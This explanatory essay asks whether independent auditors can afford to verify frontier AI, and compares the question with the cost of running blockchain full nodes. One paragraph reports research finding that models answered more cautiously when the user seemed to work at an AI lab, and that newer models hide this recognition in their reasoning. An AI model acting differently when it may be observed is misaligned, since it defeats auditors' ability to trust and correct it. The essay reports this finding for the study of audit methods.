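# Can Outside Auditors Afford to Check Frontier AI as Verification Demands Grow?

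## What auditing and verification mean, and what sets their cost

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems whose capabilities match the best available or are within about a year of it. The companies that build them publish claims about their safety, which outsiders can either trust or check. Checking requires computing power to test the systems and experts' time. If it becomes more expensive every year, who will still be able to do it independently?

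On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California followed in September with rules on who may carry out AI audits, but it does not require developers to buy one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm the slowdown. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit consists of.

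### Claims, tests and audits

Verification means establishing whether a claim is true by checking evidence rather than taking the claimant's word. For example, if a developer states how much computing power it used to train a system, an auditor can verify the figure by comparing it with the company's hardware logs. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. It can be informative even if the developer has claimed nothing, but it can also mislead. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what the tester wants to measure.

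In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer and its customers verifies the developer's safety and security claims and assesses its practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which advocates such audits, also requires the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information. It found only a few early reviews that came close to meeting this condition as of December 2025.

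An audit needs more than evaluations, because the risk may lie in something they did not cover. A developer usually has many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could establish that the flagship product is well controlled and miss a riskier internal system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, which means reading internal records and interviewing staff. Most of that work takes expert time and very little computing.

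Developers also test their own systems, often with the same kinds of evaluation and a better knowledge of how the system works. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, presents outside assessment as a complement to this internal testing. Relying on internal testing alone creates a conflict of interest, because the company doing the testing also wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early. Bringing in outsiders does not always remove this conflict. In one type of engagement that the Forum describes, outside specialists add expertise or staffing to the developer's own testing during a busy period, which can be useful but is closer to contracting than to auditing.

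Government inspectors are public officials acting under legal powers, whereas a private auditor enters under a contract, even where a statute obliges the company to sign one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets up private auditing of this kind, starting in 2028. The developer hires and may pay the auditor, but it may not tie payment to the result, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

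Many industries mix public and private auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on each product, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

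### What happens in a test

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts to shape those outputs. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of a word. Developers commonly charge by the token. An AI system is a model plus the parts around it, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent, as described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), can plan and carry out multi-step work, such as creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight.

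A run is one attempt by an AI system at one test task. The transcript records what the system wrote and did during the run, including its use of other software. The transcript may not be enough to show whether the system succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls a run a "trial", gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling the customer it has booked a flight. A tester also has to check that the airline's database now holds a reservation.

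One run per task is rarely enough either, because the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of completing it three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Testers therefore repeat each task and report how often the system succeeds. Precise estimates are expensive because halving the statistical error on a task's success rate takes four times as many runs.

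The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reports in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that it tested agents built on nine models on 71 hacking exercises. This produced 6,390 transcripts, or ten per exercise for each model, and many were as long as a novel.

The institute had good reason to look inside them. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Someone who saw only the pass rates could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of skill, a bad mistake in a test of how dangerous a system could be.

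### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, which is roughly what any paying customer sees. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had this level of access at the end of 2025. It is enough to show that a system can do something dangerous, because one clear success proves it. Showing that a system cannot do something is much harder, because a failure may come from a filter, a refusal or a badly worded prompt rather than a lack of ability.

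White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. In the fullest form Brundage and colleagues describe, it also covers the training data. An auditor can then look for the cause of a behavior as well as the behavior itself. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and may include the model's written reasoning, samples of internal logs, or the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. A developer can also supply a version of the model with most safety measures removed, so that refusals do not interfere with capability tests.

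In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that models given the same tasks tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average, but they matter to an auditor who wants to know how a system treats other users. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user, but newer ones do not, so auditors can no longer rely on reading the reasoning to detect this.

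Technical access also has limits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are no use to an auditor who has nobody to ask about them. He may be overstating this, but auditors' need to ask questions explains why part of the budget goes to interviews.

### A simple cost model

The pieces so far fit into one line of arithmetic:

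Yearly cost = audits per year × (test tasks × repeats × computing cost per run + expert hours × hourly rate)

The figures in this example are invented to show how the parts of an audit's cost combine. Suppose an audit runs 500 test tasks 8 times each, at $20 of computing per run. Those 4,000 runs cost $80,000. The audit also takes 2,000 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, which adds $300,000. One audit then costs $380,000, and four a year cost $1.52 million.

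If each run costs ten times as much, perhaps because the tasks have grown longer and the agent needs far more tokens to finish them, the year's bill rises to $4.4 million. The last column of the table instead leaves the runs at $20 and doubles the expert hours.

| Invented example | Starting case | Runs ten times dearer | Expert hours doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per audit | $80,000 | $800,000 | $80,000 |
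| Expert work per audit | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| One audit | $380,000 | $1,100,000 | $680,000 |
| Four audits a year | $1,520,000 | $4,400,000 | $2,720,000 |
| Computing's share of the bill | 21% | 73% | 12% |

If the price of a run rises tenfold, the total bill grows a little less than threefold, because labor made up most of the original bill. Computing then replaces labor as the auditor's largest expense. A further 10% rise in the price of a run would add about 7% to the bill, whereas the same rise at the start would have added about 2%.

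The total cost of auditing depends on the number of audits as well as the cost of each, and it is not obvious how many there should be. Illinois requires one a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and they want further reviews after major releases and serious incidents. The hours each audit takes depend on how much confidence people want in the result, which Brundage and colleagues grade on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

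In practice, the two terms inside the brackets affect each other. More runs produce more transcripts, and someone has to read at least some of them. If experts read one in twenty of the transcripts from the invented audit, at an hour each, the reading takes 200 of the 2,000 hours. The formula also omits some costs, including writing the tests and the time the developer's staff spend answering questions.

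### Affordable to whom?

"Affordable" can mean that the developer can afford to be audited. The Illinois duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. They could easily afford the audit on the invented figures, since $4.4 million is less than 1% of that revenue. A developer that large would probably mind the delay and the exposure of its secrets more than the fee.

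It can also mean that a body independent of the developer can pay for the auditing without the developer's money. This is a much harder test. Suppose ten such bodies, such as universities, non-profits and public agencies, have yearly budgets of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. If following one developer for a year cost $1.52 million, nine of them could afford it. At $4.4 million, six could, and several of those would have little left for anything else. The number would fall more steeply if most of the ten had small budgets.

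The second meaning determines how many checkers there are. When the developer pays, it chooses how many auditors to hire, and the Illinois law requires only one. Anyone who doubts that auditor's conclusion and wants to repeat the work needs other funding. The developer can lower this cost by giving them API credits (prepaid use of its models), but the repeat audit then depends on the goodwill of the company being audited.

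Across nine regimes in other industries, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were more involved where verification cost more. This is suggestive evidence at best that cost changes who does the checking. They judged verification cost by how invasive the audit procedure was. They also combined it with the severity of possible harm, uncertainty about the risk and the sensitivity of the information, so it is impossible to tell from nine cases how much of the pattern comes from cost.

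The effect of cost is also hard to isolate in frontier AI, because even a well-funded critic needs the developer's permission, or a law, to see anything beyond the public product. Public blockchains avoid this complication because anyone may download the record and check it without permission. A blockchain is a shared record, often of payments, that many computers keep in identical copies. New entries are added in batches, called blocks, and each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so a change to an old entry no longer matches what follows. The rules for checking entries are also public, such as the rule that nobody may spend the same coin twice. The main obstacle is the expense of running a full node, a computer that independently checks every transaction.

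## How the cost of a full node decides who can check a blockchain

People earn money for adding blocks to a blockchain. On Bitcoin, they are miners, who compete by using electricity and add a block about every ten minutes. On Ethereum, which processes payments and runs small programs, they are validators, who deposit the network's own currency and add a block every 12 seconds. Either group could try to put false information in a block. Anyone with a full node can catch them, so it matters how many people can afford one.

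### What a full node does with a new block

Suppose a new block contains a payment of 2 coins from Alice to Bob. The node downloads the block from other nodes and confirms that it follows the last block it accepted. Then it checks the digital signature on every transaction. Alice's signature is a number that anyone can check but only the holder of her secret key can produce, so a valid one shows that she approved the payment, though not that she has the coins.

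The node executes the transaction by looking Alice up in its own record of who owns what (called the state), confirming that she has at least 2 coins, and working out the new balances. On Ethereum, this step may mean running a program, such as one that swaps currencies, and comparing the result with a fingerprint of the new state in the block. If every check passes, the node saves the new balances and passes the block on. If Alice has only 1 coin, or if the block's maker has awarded itself more new coins than the rules allow, the node rejects the whole block, no matter how many miners or validators have accepted it.

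A node's owner can only rely on the stored balances if the node computed them itself. A new node therefore begins by downloading and checking every block since the first, which for Bitcoin means almost 17 years of payments, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*. After this first synchronization, the owner can set the node to delete old blocks to save space. Such a "pruned" node still checks each new block in full.

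Full nodes cannot divide the work of checking transactions among themselves. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) argued in *Ethereum Scalability and Decentralization Updates* that any blockchain is hard to scale because every full node must process every transaction. Adding a thousand nodes therefore does not let the network handle more payments, and each node's work doubles when payments double.

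### What happens if only a few people check

A large enough server could process thousands of transactions per second, as PayPal's already did in 2014. But Buterin expected only a few big businesses to have a reason to run one. They could then create a block that awarded them free money, and nobody else would have the computing resources to prove it was invalid.

Buterin (2021) made the case more fully seven years later in *The Limits to Blockchain Scalability*. He imagines a small mining operator woken at 2:35 a.m. because the network has split. A new block has credited 4.5 million extra coins to an unknown address. The operator's node rejected the block, but 79% of the network and the main websites where people look up transactions accepted it. By morning, the new coins' owners have exchanged many of them for other assets, and the change is practically impossible to undo.

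In Buterin's example, the attack works on a community of "37 node runners and 80000 passive listeners". The listeners' software checks signatures and the short header at the top of each block, and the false block passes both tests. The 37 probably know each other and can agree to change the rules in a group chat. If all the users ran full nodes, their software would automatically reject the block, and nobody but the conspirators would accept their chain. Buterin thinks it would help if even some users ran full nodes, because different users would see different balances and the resulting panic would reduce the attackers' profits. He admits that nobody knows how many nodes are enough, only that it is more than a few dozen or a few hundred.

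In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits concluded that every widely used blockchain has a privileged group that can change how it works, and that four entities were enough to disrupt Bitcoin and two to disrupt Ethereum. Most Bitcoin nodes don't take part in mining, so adding more of them doesn't spread out that power.

Both can be right, because making blocks and checking them are separate jobs. *Appendix — Methodology And Scoring Reference* (2026), by the investment firm ARK Invest and the data company Glassnode, compares Bitcoin and Ethereum with Solana, a blockchain built for much higher volumes. Nineteen validators would have to collude to halt Solana, compared with three mining pools on Bitcoin or three staking entities on Ethereum. Yet checking Solana costs far more than checking either of the others. A full node lets its owner detect and reject a false block, but it gives the owner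 no say over who makes the blocks.

### How much an ordinary computer can check

Buterin's 2021 essay assumed that most people running a full node would use a computer they already owned, and it set three limits on how much of that computer's resources the node could use.

His first limit was about 5–10% of the processor's capacity. A node needs a wide safety margin because it has to catch up quickly after losing its connection and handle transactions that have not yet reached a block. Few people would put up with a program that drained the battery and slowed everything else down. Attackers can also write transactions that take unusually long to check. In April 2026 Bitcoin developers scheduled a live demonstration of slow blocks on a test network, announced in *Consensus cleanup demo of slow blocks on signet* (2026). They designed six blocks to take between a few seconds and a minute each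 to check, and deliberately did not make them as slow as possible.

For data, he thought a home connection might manage blocks of 1–5 MB every 12 seconds. Even his upper figure is a thirtieth of the 150 MB that a connection advertised at 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second would carry in that time. Real capacity is lower because providers overstate their speeds, other programs share the line, and nodes often download and pass on the same block several times. When the company StarkWare published blocks of just 0.5 MB in a 2019 experiment, a few nodes could not handle them.

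The storage limit was 512 GB, the size of the drive in the laptop he wrote the essay on. An 8 TB drive cost about $800, but he expected many people to use someone else's node rather than buy one. More stored data also means a longer first synchronization. His own took about 15 hours, and he estimated that ten times the usage would make it take at least a week.

These costs also compound. A node keeps the most-used part of the state in fast memory and the rest on disk, arranged in layers. In Buterin's example the memory holds 4 GB and each layer is four times the size of the one before, so:

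Disk accesses per lookup ≈ log₄(size of state ÷ size of memory cache)

Ethereum's state was then about 64 GB, or 16 times the cache. Since 16 is 4 × 4, each lookup takes about two disk accesses. If capacity rises fourfold and the state grows with it to 256 GB, each lookup takes three. Each block also needs four times as many lookups, so checking it takes 4 × 3/2 = 6 times as long. The last row of the table extends this calculation by one more step.

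| Capacity | State | Disk accesses per lookup | Time to check a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 64 GB | 2 | 1× |
| 4× | 256 GB | 3 | 6× |
| 16× | 1,024 GB | 4 | 32× |

The sixfold figure is rough because databases arrange data differently. It would also be reached gradually, since raising the capacity limit allows more lookups immediately but the state takes years to grow. In the meantime, a node's owner could get back to two accesses per lookup by adding a 16 GB cache, paying for a more expensive computer to avoid slower checks.

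### The Bitcoin block-size dispute

Bitcoin's users had already fought over this trade-off. The software capped blocks at 1 MB, which allowed about seven transactions per second. Buterin warned in 2014 that a further tenfold rise in popularity would push transaction fees to nearly a dollar. Raising the cap would lower fees but give every node more work.

In August 2015 the developers Gavin Andresen and Mike Hearn released a version of Bitcoin's software, Bitcoin XT, that would have allowed 8 MB blocks from January 2016 and doubled the limit every two years. It never won enough support. In May 2017 a group of companies, together with miners who controlled more than 80% of Bitcoin's mining power, agreed to a one-off doubling of the limit. That August, some supporters of larger blocks lost patience and split off with their own currency, Bitcoin Cash, which started with an 8 MB limit. The same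 month, Bitcoin adopted a change that counted signature data only partly toward the limit, which allowed somewhat larger blocks. The organizers of the doubling plan abandoned it in November.

Both camps agreed that running a node was a nuisance. Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin engineer, noted that Andresen and two other developers, Peter Todd and Pieter Wuille, all mentioned how difficult it was. The number of nodes had barely changed between 2011 and early 2014, even as Bitcoin's popularity soared. Brave New Coin's *The Decline in Bitcoin's Full Nodes* described the number falling when a suitable rented server cost $10 to $20 a month. At that price, the inconvenience probably deterred people more than the expense did. Opponents of larger blocks feared that any extra burden would drive away more volunteers.

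Supporters of larger blocks replied that most people had never needed a node. Someone buying a coffee can use a light client, which checks only a small part of the chain, as long as exchanges and large merchants check all of it. Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin developer, later made a related point, which Dai reported when the node count fell below 47,000, a three-year low. Corallo argued that the raw number was unimportant as long as people doing substantial business in Bitcoin checked it on their own nodes. Meeting that standard would still take more than a few dozen checkers, but not 80,000.

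They also pointed out that high fees exclude people just as expensive hardware does. Being able to check a payment system does little for someone who cannot afford to use it. Fees did become that high in December 2017, when the average briefly passed $50. That ruled out most everyday purchases, although the peak was over within weeks.

*Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2018), a post on the computer-science blog Hacking Distributed, found no sound quantitative argument for any particular block size. It also reported that a much higher share of Bitcoin's nodes than of Ethereum's sat in data centers, even though Bitcoin had kept its blocks small, so small blocks alone were evidently not enough to get people to run nodes at home.

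The supporters' remaining argument was that hardware would get cheaper and make larger blocks harmless. We can test this against Bitcoin XT, which set exact sizes. Its limit would have started at 8 MB and doubled every two years, reaching 256 MB by January 2026. A 256 MB block every ten minutes is about 5 MB every 12 seconds, the top of the range that Buterin thought home connections might handle. Storage would have been a much bigger problem. Full blocks of that size add 13.5 TB a year, and a newcomer in 2026 would have had to download about 39 TB of history, which takes 72 days at 50 megabits per second.

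These figures are upper bounds, since blocks would not always have been full. A fixed limit of 8 MB would add far less data, at most 420 GB a year, so a 4 TB drive would last more than nine years. On these numbers, supporters of larger blocks had a good case for a modest increase but a poor one for open-ended doubling. Bitcoin Cash might have tested this, but it has attracted too little use to fill its larger blocks.

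### Did running a node give people any power?

The 2017 plan to double the cap failed even though miners with most of the mining power supported it. Crypto Valley Journal attributes the failure to node operators, a large portion of whom refused to run the changed software. This fits Buterin's argument, but several of the companies behind the plan had also withdrawn by then, and it is hard to say whether their withdrawal or the operators' refusal mattered more.

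A second episode had the opposite outcome. Supporters of a proposal called BIP-110 wanted to limit the pictures and other non-payment data stored in Bitcoin transactions. From August 8, 2026, their nodes rejected any block that did not carry a marker of support for the proposal. Crypto Valley Journal's *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* (2026) reports that only 2.53% of blocks had carried it in the preceding two weeks. The nodes split off from the rest of the network, and users of the main chain noticed no difference. The breakaway chain gained two blocks and then stalled, and by the following afternoon it was 111 blocks behind.

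The BIP-110 nodes rejected blocks that the great majority of miners accepted, just as Buterin wants nodes to do, but this gave their owners no influence over anyone else. In Buterin's hypothetical attack, the attackers break a rule that every full node already enforces, whereas the BIP-110 camp was trying to add a rule. Nodes seem to be better at preserving rules than at changing them, and even preserving a rule requires many nodes to enforce it. Some of the losing side later launched a separate currency that should be very cheap to check. CryptoPotato's *Ripple CTO Emeritus* describes it as having a different mining method and blocks capped at roughly 300 kB until September 2027.

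### What a node costs in 2026

ARK Invest and Glassnode calculated what the hardware for a node costs at July 2026 retail prices. The cheaper set-up in each case is a pruned node.

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Solana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned node | $151 | $465 | $10,900 |
| Full node | $289 | $730 | $20,140 |
| Disk space, pruned | 7 GB | 830 GB | 2.5 TB |
| Disk space, full | 753 GB | 1.2 TB | Memory is the main constraint |

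Solana's validators hold the accounts database in memory and need 512 GB of it, so deleting old blocks saves little. A suitable memory kit alone cost more than $18,000, after demand from AI companies had driven memory prices unusually high. Hardware does not reliably get cheaper, and even at the earlier, lower prices, Solana would have cost about ten times as much to check as Ethereum.

The Ethereum figure may be low for anyone who wants room to grow, because it assumes a 2 TB drive. A specification published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals recommends 4 TB, along with 32 GB of memory and a connection of 50 megabits per second down and 15 up. Running costs are small by comparison. A typical home set-up draws 18 watts, according to Neumueller's *Ethereum After the Merge*, a July 2026 University of Cambridge study. That is about 158 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $32 at 20 cents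 per kilowatt-hour.

For Bitcoin, better machines and software have so far outpaced the growth of the blockchain. In February 2014, a new node needed several days to synchronize 12 GB. In December 2025, the benchmark machine in *2025 Bitcoin Node Performance Tests* (Lopp, 2025) synchronized 690 GB in 12 hours and 7 minutes, even though it checked the signatures in old blocks, which the software normally skips. But the machine had a large 24 GB memory cache and fetched its data from another node on the same local network. At 50 megabits per second, the download alone would take about 31 hours. The choice of program also matters, since a rival program, btcd, needed nearly three and a half days on the same machine.

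More recently the trend has reversed. Lopp (2023), in *2023 Bitcoin Node Performance Tests*, recorded a sync time of 8 hours and 38 minutes in November 2023, about 40% longer than two years earlier, while the data grew by 35%. The comparison is approximate because the software changed between the tests and the machine may have too. The block size cap at least keeps the chain's growth steady. YCharts' *Bitcoin Blockchain Size* (2025) shows the chain growing from 587 GB to 673 GB in the year to July 2025, or about 1.6 MB per block.

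### How many people run one

Nobody knows how many Bitcoin nodes there are. The best-known counter, Bitnodes, searched for "reachable" nodes, which accept connections from strangers, so it missed many behind home routers. Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026) lists 25,034 reachable nodes on February 23, 65% of them on Tor, a network that hides a computer's location. The site, which depended on a single developer, went offline in May after its domain registration expired.

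Protos' *Bitcoin node counters go dark following Bitnodes expiry* (2026) compared the remaining estimates, which ranged from under 2,500 to nearly 350,000. The highest is a count of internet addresses, and it may not reflect the number of machines because the number of addresses in circulation had suddenly jumped about fourfold. The lowest comes from a replacement tool that its makers considered much inferior to Bitnodes. Another tracker, run by the developer Luke Dashjr, showed about 91,000. Even the lowest estimate is well above the few hundred that Buterin considered too few, but none of them measures how many node owners do substantial business in Bitcoin, which was Corallo's test.

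Ethereum has fewer nodes. Neumueller counted about 8,522, a figure that covers only discoverable nodes, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026). Only 36% of them, or roughly 3,000 machines, ran on home hardware. Three companies (Hetzner, Amazon Web Services and OVH) hosted about 40% of the total, so a change in their terms of service could remove a large share of the checkers at once. An earlier Cambridge count, reported in Blockworks' *Ethereum validator and node growth leads to emissions decline*, found 14,072 nodes in 2023, but changes in method could explain much of the drop.

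### Ethereum raises its limit

Ethereum caps the computing work in a block, measured in units of gas, rather than its size in bytes. The cap was about 15 million gas when Buterin published his limits in May 2021. The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* reports that it rose from 45 million to 60 million on November 25, 2025, after more than half of the validators signaled approval. The new cap is four times the 2021 figure, the same increase as in Buterin's example. But the usual load has only about doubled, because Ethereum has adjusted its fees since August 2021 to keep blocks half full on average.

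Buterin had thought a large increase unlikely until Ethereum found a way to store less. One of the two redesigns he had in mind, which would let nodes check blocks without keeping the state, was still at the research stage in July 2026. The increase went ahead anyway, and node owners bought bigger drives to handle it. A full node now takes up more than twice the 512 GB he set as the limit, but still costs less than many laptops.

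Developers are now trying to slow the growth of the state. Ethereum's next upgrade sharply raises the gas price of adding new entries to the state, so the network can process more transactions without making nodes much harder to run. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the developers have not yet set a date for the upgrade on the main network.

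Buterin had asked for such a price change in a later essay, *A local-node-favoring delta to the scaling roadmap*, which names disk space as the main obstacle to running a node. By then he expected cryptographic proofs to let people check blocks without repeating all the work, but he still wanted them to run their own nodes because a user without one has to ask a company's server for account balances. The company can see who is asking and can refuse to answer, and many already exclude entire countries. He proposed a lighter node that checks the whole chain but stores only the accounts and programs its owner cares about.

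## How blockchains let people check without repeating all the work

The lighter node that Buterin proposed depends on checking a block without executing every transaction in it. Developers have worked on methods for this since Bitcoin began. Each method saves the checker work by relying on something else, such as the honesty of most miners or the presence of one careful full node, and most make more work for someone else.

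### Light clients

Nakamoto's 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, which introduced the currency, described a program that downloads only the header of each block. Each header is 80 bytes, so a year of headers totals 4.2 MB, about 1/20,000 of the data added to the full chain in the year to July 2025.

Suppose Bob wants to know whether a block contains Alice's payment. The block's maker has built a Merkle tree by computing a fingerprint of each transaction, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on up to a single one that goes in the block's header. A full node sends Bob the payment and the fingerprints he needs to recompute the top one. For a block of 4,096 transactions, he needs 12 fingerprints, or 384 bytes. Bob's program combines them with the payment's fingerprint and compares the result with the one in the header.

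A match proves the payment is in the block, but not that Alice had the coins, since the light client keeps no record of balances. Bob has to infer that from the blocks miners add afterwards, assuming most miners would refuse to build on a false block. Nakamoto calculated how long a recipient should wait. If an attacker controls 10% of the mining power, the chance of overtaking the honest chain falls below 0.1% after five further blocks. At 30% it takes 24 blocks, and at 45% it takes 340. With half the mining power or more, the attacker always catches up eventually. The calculation is for an attacker trying to take back a payment, but a light client that receives a false block also depends on honest miners outpacing the attacker.

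In July 2015 the assumption about miners failed without an attack. Bitcoin had just tightened a rule, and a small miner who had not upgraded produced an invalid block. Miners with about half of the network's mining power were building on new blocks without fully checking them, according to a Bitcoin.org alert quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, and they extended the invalid chain. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists six invalid blocks from that day and three from the next. Full nodes with current software rejected them all. The wiki advised people with light clients to wait for extra blocks or connect to a single server they trusted.

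### Fraud proofs

Nakamoto suggested that full nodes could send out an alert when they found an invalid block, and the light client would then download the whole block to confirm the problem. But anyone could use false alarms to force light clients to download block after block. *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) describes a much smaller alert that the recipient can check immediately.

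In this design, the block's maker must publish a fingerprint of the state at regular points inside the block as well as at the end. For example, in a block of 1,000 transactions with a fingerprint after every ten, a full node might execute them all and find that one group of ten does not produce the published fingerprint. It then sends out those ten transactions, the balances they touch, and the Merkle paths that tie both to the block. The light client executes only those ten transactions, finds the same mismatch, and permanently rejects the block. The same check lets it dismiss a false alarm with little computation.

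The light client now needs a connection to at least one honest full node, and a warning that arrives in time, instead of needing most miners to be honest. But no warning can mean either that the block is valid or that nobody checked it, so the client has to wait before it accepts any block. The owners of full nodes still pay for all the checking.

Fraud proofs have become important for rollups, which are separate networks that process transactions and post the data to Ethereum. Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia* describes a test version on one of them. Two parties who disagree about a result narrow the dispute to a single block before the system executes anything. Repeated halving makes this fast, since 20 rounds are enough to find one disputed step among a million. Users also had to trust the Optimism Foundation and a security council, which could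 together upgrade the software.

### Data availability sampling

A dishonest block maker can defeat fraud proofs by publishing the header and withholding part of the block, because nobody can prove fraud in data they haven't seen. A few missing bytes are enough to hide an invalid transaction, so a light client that downloaded a random 1% of the block would almost certainly miss the gap.

Al-Bassam and colleagues make the gap easier to find by having the block's maker first encode the data with a method called Reed-Solomon coding. Suppose a block consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. The maker plots them as the first two points on a straight line, extends the line to get the next two points, 7 and 9, and publishes all four. Any two of them are enough to redraw the line and recover the original numbers. Real blocks need curves instead of lines, but any half of the pieces still restores the whole.

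The maker now has to withhold more than half of the pieces to hide even one byte. A light client that asks for one piece at random will find it missing at least half the time. The chance that a withheld block passes *k* random requests is therefore at most 1 in 2ᵏ. That is about one in a thousand for ten requests and one in a billion for 30, however large the block is.

The maker could also cheat by filling the extra pieces with junk, so that half the pieces are no longer enough to restore the data. With the simple code, a full node needs all the original data to prove this. Al-Bassam and colleagues instead arrange the data in a square and encode every row and column, so that a single bad row or column proves the cheating. The client then needs more samples, because a maker can hide data by withholding just over a quarter of the pieces. With 30 requests, the chance of missing this is about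 one in 5,600, and it takes about 72 requests to reduce it to one in a billion.

Sampling also works only if enough clients do it. A dishonest maker can answer the first few clients in full and then stop, and those clients will wrongly accept the block. If many clients take samples and pass them on, full nodes can collect enough pieces to rebuild the block. Al-Bassam and colleagues show that sending requests anonymously and in random order helps, because the maker cannot single out one client to deceive.

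### Sampling on Ethereum

The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the network's development, reports that data availability sampling went live on Ethereum on December 3, 2025. The system, PeerDAS, covers blobs, the batches of data that rollups post. It splits the encoded data into 128 columns, any 64 of which are enough to restore the rest.

An ordinary full node stores four columns for about 18 days and samples another four, according to documentation from Consensys, which makes one of Ethereum's node programs. If all eight were random picks, a block with withheld data would pass one node's test about once in 370 attempts. One node's test is a weak guarantee on its own, but the guarantee becomes strong when thousands of nodes run the test.

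Storing only some of the columns saves a lot of space. Consensys put the old storage requirement at about 100 GB for six blobs per block. At 14 blobs, storing everything would take about 233 GB, while storing four of the 128 columns takes about 15 GB, even though the encoding doubles the data.

Large validators have to handle more of the data. According to Optimism's guide to the design, anyone staking at least 1,824 ETH (Ethereum's currency) must handle at least 64 columns, and anyone staking 3,872 ETH must handle all 128. Whoever builds a block also has to compute cryptographic proofs that the pieces are correct and send everything out in time. Sigma Prime's *Scaling Ethereum with PeerDAS and Distributed Blob Building* proposes spreading that work over the nodes that hold all the columns, because they tend to have faster connections.

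PeerDAS also created a new thing to check. Before the upgrade, every full node had every blob, so nobody had to check whether the data was available. Now a node can advertise columns that it does not reliably supply, and Ethernal, a blockchain software vendor, notes that repeated requests are the only way to detect this. Developers have built a monitoring tool that makes these requests.

In two steps, the second on January 7, 2026, Ethereum raised its target from six to 14 blobs per block and its maximum from nine to 21. Rollups did not fill the new space. *Blob Analysis after Fusaka and BPO Updates* found that blocks with 16 or more blobs were extremely rare. The network missed 0.77% to 1.79% of block slots at those blob counts, compared with about 0.5% at lower counts. The analysis recommended no further increase until the miss rate at high blob counts returned to normal and rollups needed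 the space.

### Validity proofs

A light client that relies on fraud proofs has to wait in case someone submits one. A validity proof arrives with the block and shows that the block was executed correctly, so the client doesn't have to wait or repeat the execution.

A powerful computer, called a prover, executes the block and records every step in a very large table, where each row must follow from the previous one by fixed rules. In STARKs, a widely used family of proofs, the prover then encodes the table with the same kind of code that sampling uses, so that one false step causes errors in a large part of the encoded version. The prover takes a Merkle fingerprint of the encoded table, which prevents it from changing the table later. It then reveals the contents of a few positions, which the fingerprint determines so that the prover can't choose convenient ones. The checker tests those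 positions and accepts or rejects the whole block.

A dishonest prover can keep trying different tables until the positions happen to look right. Cryptographers express the number of attempts this should take in bits, so 100 bits means about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Kadianakis (2025) warned in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that many systems for proving Ethereum blocks relied on mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers had since disproved. A system advertised at 100 bits might offer only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. Anyone who can forge a proof can create coins from nothing. Kadianakis set a target of 128 bits by the end of 2026, without relying on conjectures.

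Proving every block used to be far too slow and expensive. Ethproofs, a public dashboard, recorded an average time of 16 minutes 44 seconds and an average cost of $1.69 per proof in late January 2025. By December 8, the averages were 15.9 seconds and 3.76 cents. Ethereum adds about 2.6 million blocks a year, so proving all of them would have cost about $4.4 million at the January average and about $99,000 at the December average. The December figure is less than $12 a year for each of the 8,522 nodes that Neumueller counted.

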